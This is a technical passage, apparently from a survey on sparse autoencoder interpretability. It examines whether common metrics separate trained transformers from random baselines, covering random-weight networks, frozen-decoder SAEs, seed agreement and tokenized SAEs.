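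If the conflict is real, it has at least two possible explanations. One is that SAEs with too low an L0 could learn the same wrong directions with every seed. In the five-feature model, correlations in the data determined which feature leaked into which latents, and those correlations don't change with the seed. Another is that an L0 of 80 may be too high for GPT-2, and each run may use the extra active latents differently. Comparing seeds in the 50-feature toy model at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18 would show whether SAEs with the wrong L0 can still have high agreement between seeds.

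In that toy model, the data determine the correct L0, and the SAE that used it recovered every feature. The same setting should therefore give the highest seed agreement and the least mixing. If the two measures are best at different settings on a language model, either its activations are not sums of directions from a fixed list, or current SAEs fail to find that list. In either case, an L0 of 10 can still be wrong for Gemma 2 2B, because it gives worse latents by several measures. But there may be no single L0 or dictionary size that is right for every latent, so the claim that a latent is a feature of the model is stronger if SAEs trained with a range of reasonable settings contain close matches to it.

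## Dictionaries trained on randomly initialized transformers

If a latent has close matches across a range of SAE settings, it probably doesn't depend on one dictionary size or L0. But the language model may still not have learned the pattern the latent tracks. Words recur in text, and certain words appear together when a text is about a particular topic. Some of this structure would reach the activations of an untrained network, and researchers can find out how much by training SAEs on transformers with random weights.

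### The logic of a null model

A null model is a comparison case that lacks the structure under test but is otherwise as similar as possible. To test for structure that a language model learned, researchers can run the same text through the same architecture with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues instead test the SAE by keeping the trained model and leaving parts of the SAE random.

Suppose 80% of latents from a trained model have an interpretability score above 0.8, compared with 20% of latents from the randomly initialized version. A score above 0.8 is then four times as likely in the trained model, so it is reasonable evidence of learned structure. If the share in the randomly initialized version is 78%, such a score is about equally likely in both and is almost no evidence of learning. A latent from the trained model could still match a direction the model learned, but its score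 would not be a reason to think so.

Heap and colleagues cite a precedent from image recognition, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a classifier's answer. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps, even though the classifier could no longer recognise anything. These maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. A map that outlines a bird can therefore seem to show what a bird classifier uses when it only shows the edges in the image.

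### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues applied the same test to SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Random, but fixed for each token | Random |
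| Step 0 | Pythia's published starting values | Pythia's published starting values |
| Control | New random noise at every position | Learned |

A token embedding is the vector that represents a token at the input of the network. For the two re-randomized versions, the team replaced each trained matrix with weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. These versions keep the scale of the trained weights but lose their arrangement.

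The control tests the scoring procedure. It replaces each token's embedding with new noise every time the token appears, so a word such as "papers" has no consistent effect on the activations, and a description based on the text can't predict them. A high score for the control would have meant that the scoring procedure was faulty.

The team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, each on 100 million tokens, with k = 32 and 64 latents per residual stream dimension. This gives 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored those descriptions. The main measure was the AUROC for fuzzing.

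### Similar scores with and without training

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scoring gave a similar result. The random versions scored relatively low in Pythia-70M, but the gap between the random and trained versions narrowed in the larger models.

Many latents from random networks are easy to describe. In the step 0 version of Pythia-6.9B, the strongest examples of one latent at layer 4 are all on the word "papers", and its description mentions academic papers and court documents. In the version with random weights and learned embeddings, a latent at layer 12 responds to "small". Descriptions like these deserve their high scores because a scorer can use them to predict where the latent is active, but no training was necessary to make the latents this predictable.

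Each average covers only 100 latents, so similar scores do not prove that the SAEs are equally interpretable. If the AUROC varied between latents with a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages for two equally interpretable SAEs would typically differ by about 0.03 by chance. A real difference of that size at one layer could easily go unnoticed.

Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier to tell apart. But dictionary size alone may not explain why the gap between trained and random models narrowed. When the team varied dictionary size from 16 to 128 latents per dimension on Pythia-160M, the versions kept the same order.

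Reconstruction measures did not reliably separate trained from random networks either. The random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the control in explained variance and in the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The step 0 version differed from the trained model more than the re-randomized versions did, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the weights, which training can change greatly. A null model whose weights have the wrong scale can therefore differ from the trained model for reasons largely unrelated to what the model learned.

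Training the SAEs on more data, 1 billion tokens, gave similar results for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The team also trained much smaller SAEs on Pythia-1B, with two latents per dimension and k = 4. These explained clearly less variance, but their interpretability scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs. The score was therefore insensitive both to a large drop in reconstruction quality and to whether the transformer had been trained. It did fall when the SAEs were trained on only 1 million tokens, slightly at the earliest layers of Pythia-1B and much more at later ones.

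### Why loss recovered doesn't help

Loss recovered is unreliable for random networks, even though it depends on what the model's later layers do with the reconstruction. Its scale runs from 0% for the model with its activations replaced by zeros to 100% for the untouched model, which makes sense only if the untouched model predicts text much better. A random network predicts badly in both cases. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. If a random network has a loss of 10.9 when untouched, 10.8 with zeros and 10.85 with reconstructions, the score is 0.05/0.1, or 50%. If the loss with reconstructions were 10.7 instead, the score would be −100%. In a trained model with a loss of 3.0 when untouched and 12.0 with zeros, the same change of 0.15 would move the score by less than 2 percentage points.

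Heap and colleagues treat loss recovered as meaningful only for the trained version, because a random network has no useful predictions for an SAE to preserve. The remaining measures don't depend on the model's predictions, so they can be compared across all five versions, but they also wouldn't change if the later layers stopped using the latents' directions.

### How a random matrix preserves superposition

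One possible explanation for the results is that the input to the network is already in superposition and random weights leave it that way. Heap and colleagues show how this works for multiplication by a matrix. Let z be a list of feature activities that are mostly small and occasionally large. Let the columns of D be the features' directions, with more features than dimensions, and let ε be a small amount of Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The input is

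x = Dz + ε

Now multiply it by any weight matrix W:

x′ = Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The output has the same form as the input, with the same activities z, but the directions are now the columns of WD and the noise has covariance WΣWᵀ. An SAE that could recover the directions in D from x might therefore recover those in WD from x′, and its latents would be active on the same inputs.

For example, if the feature directions are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and W has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 1), the new directions are (0, 1), (1.6, 1.4) and (1.6, 0.2). If only the third feature is active, with a strength of 2, the input is (−1.2, 1.6) and the output is (3.2, 0.4). This is twice the new third direction, so the output still contains one active feature.

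The angles between directions change considerably in this small example, but they change much less in a wide layer. If W is a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two perpendicular directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 after the multiplication. Nearly perpendicular features therefore stay nearly perpendicular, which makes them easier to recover.

The derivation leaves out the nonlinear parts of a transformer and its attention layers, which mix information from different tokens. To see whether a nonlinearity destroys the structure, Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a random two-layer ReLU network. When plotted, the inputs lay mostly along three arms, one for each feature. The outputs also formed three arms, with fewer points between them. This suggested a second explanation, that random networks make their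 inputs sparser.

### Whether random networks add sparsity

Heap and colleagues tested both explanations on synthetic activations like those that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used in 2022. They placed 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five active on average and some correlation between features. As in the earlier study, SAEs could recover these features almost perfectly from the inputs.

The team then passed the inputs through a random two-layer network. They had no list of true directions for the outputs, so they used an indirect measure, the sparsity of the code an SAE could find for a given explained variance. They compared this with the result for Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the synthetic activations but no sparse features.

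SAEs found much sparser codes for the synthetic activations than for the noise, but the difference was small once both had passed through the random network. Heap and colleagues conclude that the outputs of random networks are fairly sparse regardless of the input. If so, the indirect measure is a poor sign of superposition, because an SAE can find a sparse code for a random network's output even when the input was pure noise.

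They repeated the experiment on GloVe vectors, an older set of word vectors learned from which words occur near each other. SAEs found somewhat sparser codes for these than for matching noise, but the gap was smaller than for the synthetic activations. As before, SAEs found sparser codes for both after they were passed through a random network. This test used a single random seed. They also trained SAEs on Pythia's own token embeddings, but the results they describe are for GloVe.

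These experiments make both explanations plausible, but Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a transformer. In the main experiment, the version with random embeddings also scored well in Pythia-6.9B, so high scores don't require learned structure in the embeddings. Even random embeddings give every occurrence of a token the same vector, so the input at each position is one of about 50,000 vectors. This is an extreme case of a sparse code, and the derivation applies to it too, with a z that has a single nonzero entry.

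The control gives little support to the idea that networks make noise sparser. Its reconstruction error tended to rise from layer to layer, while the other versions' errors fell. But the control has trained weights, and the toy experiments used random ones. A more direct test would give a transformer with random weights new noise at every position. The interpretability scores would be at chance, but the reconstruction error at each layer would show whether random layers alone make activations easier to code sparsely.

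### From "can interpret" to "do not distinguish"

Heap and colleagues released the first version of the paper in early 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. That title might lead a reader to decide that SAEs find meaning where there is none, and so to distrust every latent. The title they used when they presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 is about the metrics instead, and implies only that the usual scores can't show whether a latent depends on learning.

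The first title is still defensible in one sense. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network preserves or amplifies the sparse structure of its input, and SAEs might describe this basic computation faithfully. A latent for "papers" in a random network tracks a real variable in the data, but a good description of that latent is not evidence that the network learned something about papers.

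The paper's claim is also narrower than either title. Heap and colleagues say that the scores can be similar "under certain conditions", and that they are not claiming SAEs capture nothing extra from trained transformers. They report that latents from trained models are more complex and abstract, particularly in later layers. For example, token entropy rose with depth in the trained model but not in the random ones. Their evidence comes from one family of models, one text collection and one explainer model. They recommend that researchers routinely compare SAEs with random baselines and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

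### Where training does make a difference

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random baseline in 2023, on a one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. An SAE trained on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for them. They concluded that training the transformer gives its activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

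This conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of the latents, but Heap and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores also separated the trained and shuffled models. They see this as consistent with their own finding that random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Model size may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ. Bricken and colleagues studied the neurons inside a layer, while Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, which carries the token embeddings forward directly. Bricken and colleagues also used a form of simulation scoring that included weak and medium activity, which is a harder test than the fuzzing Heap and colleagues used.

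Bricken and colleagues also argue that the input text can't explain everything about a latent. SAE training doesn't use the model's later weights, so any match between a latent's description and its effect on the output must come from the model. A latent in a random network could be active on Arabic text, but there would be no reason to expect it to make Arabic words more likely to follow.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers trained on written records of chess games. The moves determine where every piece stands, so researchers can check latents against facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a certain square. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from the trained chess models than from randomly initialized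 ones.

Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In language, many meaningful concepts are rare, so the sparse patterns in a text tend to be meaningful. But in chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once) may not be sparse. The scoring method could explain the difference just as well. A knight's position depends on a whole sequence of moves, so a latent that tracks single tokens in the game record would fail the chess test. The same latent could get an excellent fuzzing score, because its description only has to predict where it is active. A language test that required latents to track something beyond the visible words might also separate trained from random transformers.

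Agreement across seeds distinguishes SAEs trained on a trained model from those trained on a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with several seeds on a randomly initialized GPT-2, using the same settings as for the trained model. They call this the dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. On the random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable. The result held over a wide range of cosine similarity thresholds, so it doesn't depend on the usual choice of 0.7. However, latents from the random model could get high detection scores.

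This makes seed agreement stronger evidence. If agreement came only from the method, as it does with principal component analysis, SAEs would have agreed equally well on the random GPT-2. The high agreement on the trained model must therefore depend on something training adds to the activations. That could be a set of directions the model computes with, or a statistical regularity that makes one dictionary easier to find than the alternatives.

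The collapse also complicates the idea that SAEs on random networks simply recover features already in the input. If they did, the same features should appear in every run. The runs may find latents for the same words but with different directions. Each activation in this experiment is a sum of 64 latents, so a token's vector can be divided among them in many ways, and the matching rule compares only directions. Comparing when the latents are active would show whether they track the same words.

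Researchers could also apply the null model to individual latents instead of only to averages. They could run the trained and random versions of a model on the same text, then look for a latent in the random version that is active on the same tokens as a given latent in the trained one. If they found one, learning would not be needed to explain when the trained model's latent is active, although the trained model might still use the latent's direction. If random versions with several seeds had no such latent, the pattern would be much more likely to depend on what the model had learned.

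## Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values, the reverse of the comparison with random transformers. If SAEs score well because they learn the right directions, an SAE with random directions should score much worse.

### Three baselines

Each baseline restricts either the encoder or the decoder:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, every decoder direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
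- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder weights stay random. Training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and decoder directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the encoder learns freely, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The team trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text each time. The dictionaries had 32 latents per dimension, which gives 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The baselines used the same data order and training settings as the fully trained SAEs. These are the average results over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

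| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results. Explained variance was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 with the soft-frozen decoder and about 0.6 with either part fully frozen.

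No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match full training in sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder.

### Interpretability depends on the encoder

For the automated interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and predicted which of 100 text sequences would activate each latent. BatchTopK SAEs averaged 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

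This difference matters because the score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so its high score doesn't show that random activity patterns are interpretable. Only the SAE with a frozen encoder tests that, and its latents were much harder to describe.

Still, 30% is a substantial share for random encoder weights. With an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents, the average latent is active on about one token in 460. A frozen-encoder latent is therefore active on only the few tokens whose activations extend furthest in a random direction, and those tokens may have something in common. The highest-scoring latents from the partly random SAEs included ones for future events and deadlines, measurements, and words for kindness.

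The team also compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on the image model CLIP by looking at the images that activated rare latents. Some trained latents were clearer than random ones at two of the four layers, but many trained latents at the other two layers were ambiguous.

### Moving Paris to Japan

The causal editing scores come from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether changing an SAE's latents can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, to make the language model place Paris in Japan, researchers take these steps:

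1. Use the SAE to encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo".
2. Train a mask to choose which latents should take their values from "Tokyo", and replace those values in the code for "Paris".
3. Decode the edited code, put the result back into the model and let it continue the text.

The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. RAVEL scores the changed country as "cause" and the unchanged language as "isolation", then averages the two. For SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, an average of 0.717.

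An edit that changes nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation on RAVEL, so a useless SAE can get about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama failed to train and had an explained variance of 0, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, all the scores were between 0.49 and 0.52. Ghosh and colleagues report scores of about 0.49 for fully trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, so the problem isn't confined to the models in this experiment. Similar RAVEL scores in these cases give little evidence about whether a trained SAE is better than a random one.

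The test is more informative on layer 12 of Gemma, where the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72, which is 0.22 above 0.5. The frozen encoder kept about two thirds of that margin and the frozen decoder about a quarter. The frozen decoder did somewhat better in the paper's comparison of sparsity levels, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 at an L0 of 160 or more, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Only the soft-frozen decoder did as well as full training, reaching 0.78 at an L0 of 320.

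Even a good RAVEL score doesn't show that individual latents are features. The mask is trained on examples and can select many latents at once, so their directions may add up to the right change even if none of them represents a country.

### How often full training wins

Korznikov and colleagues compared the fully trained SAEs with 30 sets of frozen ones, covering two SAE designs, three model layers and both ways of drawing the random starts. Full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better one-latent probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20.

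Many of the exceptions involve SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder, which were never significantly worse at causal editing and were significantly worse at probing in only two of six comparisons. SAEs with a fully frozen part were significantly worse at causal editing in 20 of 24 comparisons. The other four were all on layer 19 of Gemma, where RAVEL barely separates good SAEs from bad ones. A comparison with three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so the soft-frozen results don't show that the SAEs are equally good.

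The probing results also depend on how many latents the classifier can use. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin estimated that one-latent probing scores from single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The frozen decoder's gap of 0.03 is below that threshold. With five latents, the gaps of 0.05 for the frozen decoder and 0.13 for the soft-frozen one are both above the threshold of 0.012. Chanin measured these thresholds on a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide.

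Korznikov and colleagues use the five-latent results to answer the objection that SAEs might represent features with groups of latents instead of single ones. They point out that the best baseline is only 3 to 8% below full training. But on layer 12 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE misclassifies 15% of examples, compared with 20% for the frozen decoder and 28% for the soft-frozen one. This considerable difference gives some support to the idea that groups of trained latents carry information that the baselines lack.

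### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it is also the least random baseline. Suppose a latent starts with the direction s, and the model has a feature with a perpendicular direction f, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

d = 0.8s + 0.6f

This has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with s, so it satisfies the constraint. Its similarity with f is 0.6, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma. Training has therefore moved the latent a long way toward f, even though it is still closer to its random start.

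Several such latents can represent the feature together. If k latents have starts perpendicular to f and to one another, and each moves toward f in this way, their f parts add up while their random parts partly average out. With the best equal activities, the share of the feature's squared length that remains unexplained is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36k)

This is 64% for one latent but only 15% for ten, so a soft-frozen dictionary could reconstruct a feature well without any single latent matching it.

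Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint makes learning real features practically impossible. They calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 random starts has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. A latent is therefore extremely unlikely to match the feature exactly, but the calculation doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6.

They also tested stricter constraints on layer 12 of Gemma. The table adds the fully frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, and the highest similarity that a latent could reach with a feature perpendicular to its start:

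| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No constraint | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The scores change little between minimum similarities of 0.80 and 0.95, which Korznikov and colleagues take as evidence that the metrics can't be used to establish meaningful learning. But the largest improvement comes from letting the directions move even slightly. A minimum similarity of 0.95 limits movement to about 18 degrees but raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and causal editing from 0.56 to 0.68, so much of the soft-frozen decoder's success depends on what it learns.

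The fully frozen decoder in the main results also uses some information from the data. Its directions are drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they favour the directions in which activations vary most. On layer 12, matching the covariance raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 but hardly changes the causal editing results. Covariance describes only the overall shape of the activations, so this baseline is still a fair test of whether an SAE needs to learn individual features.

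### Lazy training

The soft-frozen baseline came from observing that after 5% of ordinary training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions were still close to their random starting values, though the SAE already explained most of the variance. Explained variance was 0.80 at that point and 0.82 after 10% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end. At 10%, the directions' similarities to their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may undergo lazy training, in which small weight changes greatly reduce the loss. If so, an SAE mostly learns to combine nearly random directions efficiently instead of finding the model's features.

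*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* gives some support to this account of early training. It finds that with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged even though dictionaries from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

The hypothesis is less convincing for fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen constraint, which keeps each direction at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value, lowers explained variance from 0.85 to 0.79, so ordinary training must move at least some directions further. Agreement between seeds also keeps rising long after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving, which suggests that the directions are still changing in a consistent way.

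However, high agreement between seeds doesn't rule out lazy training as Korznikov and colleagues define it. Two latents with perpendicular starts s and t could move to 0.8s + 0.6t and 0.6s + 0.8t. Both would satisfy the constraint, yet their similarity to each other would be 0.96. Researchers could train soft-frozen SAEs from several seeds and measure their agreement. If agreement were high, the small movements would reflect something reproducible in the activations.

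### Matches by chance

Sparse probing gives large dictionaries another advantage. It selects the best latent for each concept, so a dictionary needs only one good match among tens of thousands. For a given direction in Gemma's activation space, the closest of 73,728 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.09. This is low, but more than four times the typical similarity of two random directions. It may be enough to classify texts if the concept strongly affects the activations.

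A good probing score from a single latent is weak evidence that an SAE has learned a concept as a separate feature. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen encoder, initialized from the covariance of the activations, had an explained variance of −0.02, so it reconstructed activations no better than their average would. Its best single latents still classified texts with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing.

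### What the authors claim and how others use random controls

Korznikov and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted with the paper called them "barely better than random baselines". In the abstract they published for ICML 2026, they instead conclude that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and in the revised paper they describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments support this narrower claim better, because a score that can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one can't show whether trained SAEs are good or bad.

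Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines with the same data and settings, use several seeds where possible, and compare the results on each metric separately.

Better measures can reveal differences that the usual scores miss. On synthetic data with known features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started another dictionary-learning method from either a trained TopK decoder or a random dictionary. With the trained decoder, the recovery score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds, while the random dictionary started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. In Chanin's synthetic tests, almost all trained SAEs had a probing accuracy above 0.99 with 16 latents, but their similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

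*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses SAEs with frozen random decoders as a control on image models. With the same sparsity penalty, these SAEs left more variance unexplained than trained ones, despite having two to five times as many active latents. In a test comparing the effects of removing matched latents, 12% to 70% of matches in other trained SAEs passed, but none of the 3,200 matches in random-decoder SAEs did in any setting.

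This control shows that the test rejects unrelated directions, but it is easy to beat. By the paper's standard, two latents make nearly the same change at the layer where researchers remove them only if their decoder directions have a similarity of at least about 0.87. A random direction almost never comes that close to a learned one. A soft-frozen decoder would be a harder control, because its latents could move toward the same directions as the trained SAE's.

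## Token identity and input statistics as the explanation

Many latents from random transformers respond to single words, such as "papers" or "small". Trained models also yield many latents of this kind, so the text itself might explain much of what an SAE finds. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers train an SAE on activations from some body of text, and its average loss depends mostly on patterns that are common in that text.
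2. With enough latents, the cheapest sparse code has one latent for each common pattern.
3. A common pattern leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, even if the model's later layers never use it.

If all three premises hold, an SAE may have a latent for a pattern whether or not the model treats that pattern as a unit. The first premise follows from the definition of the loss. Random transformers support the third, since their untrained layers still pass on information about words. The second is less certain, because it depends on the dictionary size and on how patterns combine. The conclusion is only that an SAE may have such latents, so it doesn't show that any particular latent merely reflects the text.

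### A model that draws animals

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the Apollo Research post on activation space, uses an imaginary model that draws animals to illustrate the problem. Its first thirty layers turn a request like "draw me a giraffe" into about fifty numbers for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone, without using the concept "giraffe".

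Bushnaq guesses that an SAE trained on the later layers would still find latents for giraffes and elephants. Suppose that animals vary along 50 attributes, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others, and that a giraffe lies about 1 above or below the average on each. An SAE with two latents per attribute, one for high values and one for low, would have 100 latents and would reconstruct a giraffe with 50 of them active and a total activity of 50. A single giraffe latent gives the same reconstruction with an activity of √50, or about 7.1. If the dictionary is large enough to have a latent for every animal, both L0 and the L1 penalty are lower with one latent per animal.

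The giraffe latent alone reconstructs a fat giraffe imperfectly because it gets one attribute wrong. A larger dictionary has room for a "fat giraffe" latent, which removes the error without activating a second latent. The model stores only fifty numbers, but someone who found 1,000 such latents in that fifty-dimensional space might conclude that it stores 1,000 animals in superposition.

An intervention could distinguish the two accounts. If someone set the fifty numbers to the values for a unicorn, this model would draw one even if it had never seen one in training, whereas a model that drew from a list of known animals would probably fail. Changing the SAE's training text is a less decisive test, since a latent can disappear because the new text lacks the concept. That makes it hard to say what the partial match Peng and colleagues found between text collections implies about the models.

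One objection is that language models do many different things, but only a few of them on any one input. A dictionary that uses 1,000 latents for animals has fewer left for Latin grammar or computer code, so an SAE might do better with 100 attribute latents shared by all animals. This limits the second premise for small dictionaries, but less so as the dictionary grows, so the problem should be worse in large SAEs.

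*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a later version of the example, in which the model uses both animals and attributes. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use furriness to predict allergies or use size for houses and economies as well as animals. The activation for an elephant equals both the elephant direction and a sum of fifty attribute directions. If the elephant latent and the attribute latents were all active at full strength, the reconstruction would be twice the activation. At half strength the reconstruction would be correct, but a circuit that reads the elephant direction would get half its input from the elephant latent and half from the attribute latents, so no latent's activity would equal the variable that the circuit uses.

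One reader objected that these elephants are only combinations of attributes, like blue squares, so the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq accepted this but replied that the elephant direction is still special if some circuits depend on it. The elephant latent is therefore a feature of the model if circuits depend on that direction, and a mere pattern if none do. If the activations are the same in both cases, an SAE trained on them will find the same dictionary, so we can't tell from the dictionary which case is true.

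### How much the current token explains

The simplest pattern in a text is the identity of the current token. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) argue that common tokens and short phrases dominate SAE training because they occur far more often than anything else. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, about 2,000 short sequences of tokens are each more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence.

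These short sequences also account for much of each activation. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the activation at the end of a text with the activation when the model receives only the last token, and found the two very similar, even in later layers. In GPT-2, the last three tokens were usually enough for a good approximation. Cosine similarity alone could be misleading, because all activations at a layer may share a large common part, but they also checked which single token gave the most similar activation. In more than 20% of cases, it was the text's own last token or a close variant, even for a Gemma model with a vocabulary of about 256,000.

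Activations computed from only the last few tokens approximate the full activations well in squared error, but the longer account of *Tokenized SAEs* points out that substituting them doesn't preserve the model's predictions. An SAE can therefore remove much of its loss by representing recent tokens, while the model depends on information that makes up a smaller part of the activation.

To see how many latents this affects, Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 on individual tokens and recorded which latents activated in a public SAE at layer 8. These tokens activated 76% of the latents. They then tried to predict which tokens would activate each of these latents. The token with the strongest effect was a correct prediction for 39% of them, and at least one of the activating tokens was correct for 66%.

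They estimate that 35 to 45% of latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Of the first 21 latents in the SAE, nine were for single tokens such as "told" and "Pier", and four were for small sets such as "weeks", "months" and "years". The percentages overlap and come from medium-sized SAEs, so they don't show that 70% of latents in general are uninteresting. A latent can respond to a token in isolation and still depend on context in ordinary text.

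### Adding a lookup table

Dooms and Wilhelm proposed giving the SAE the current token directly, so that it doesn't have to spend latents on representing it. A tokenized SAE adds a vector T(t) for the current token t to the usual reconstruction:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + T(t)

T is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector starts as a scaled copy of the activation the token produces by itself, and training then adjusts it. The encoder is unchanged, so the table affects the latents only by changing what they have to reconstruct. In a text about rivers, for example, the table can supply what all uses of "bank" have in common, and the latents can add what is specific to rivers.

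On layer 8 of GPT-2, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores six to ten times faster in training. On the larger Pythia-1.4B, the reconstructions of ordinary TopK SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% at layer 12 and 15.5% at layer 20. With tokenized SAEs, the increases were 4.5% and 12.1%, although all these SAEs had short training runs.

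Part of the gain may come from the SAE's larger size. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 12,288 latents, and the table roughly tripled the SAE's total size. The token's vector is also active at every position without counting towards L0. Comparing the tokenized SAE with an ordinary SAE of the same total size would give a better estimate of how much the token itself explains.

The final table doesn't provide a clean estimate either. Dooms and Wilhelm found that about 0.5 to 0.6 of each token's original vector remained in the table after training in GPT-2, and about 0.4 to 0.45 in Pythia-1.4B. But this share depended on the starting balance between table and latents, and could settle near 0.3 from one start and 0.5 from another.

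The remaining latents were less tied to single tokens. In every tokenized SAE the team tested, fewer than 5% of latents responded strongly to a token by itself. In a blind comparison, the researchers also scored 20 latents from each of several SAEs for complexity, from 1 (follows single tokens) to 5 (follows deep meaning), and for consistency, from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 | Complexity | Consistency |
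|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| L1 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| L1 with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
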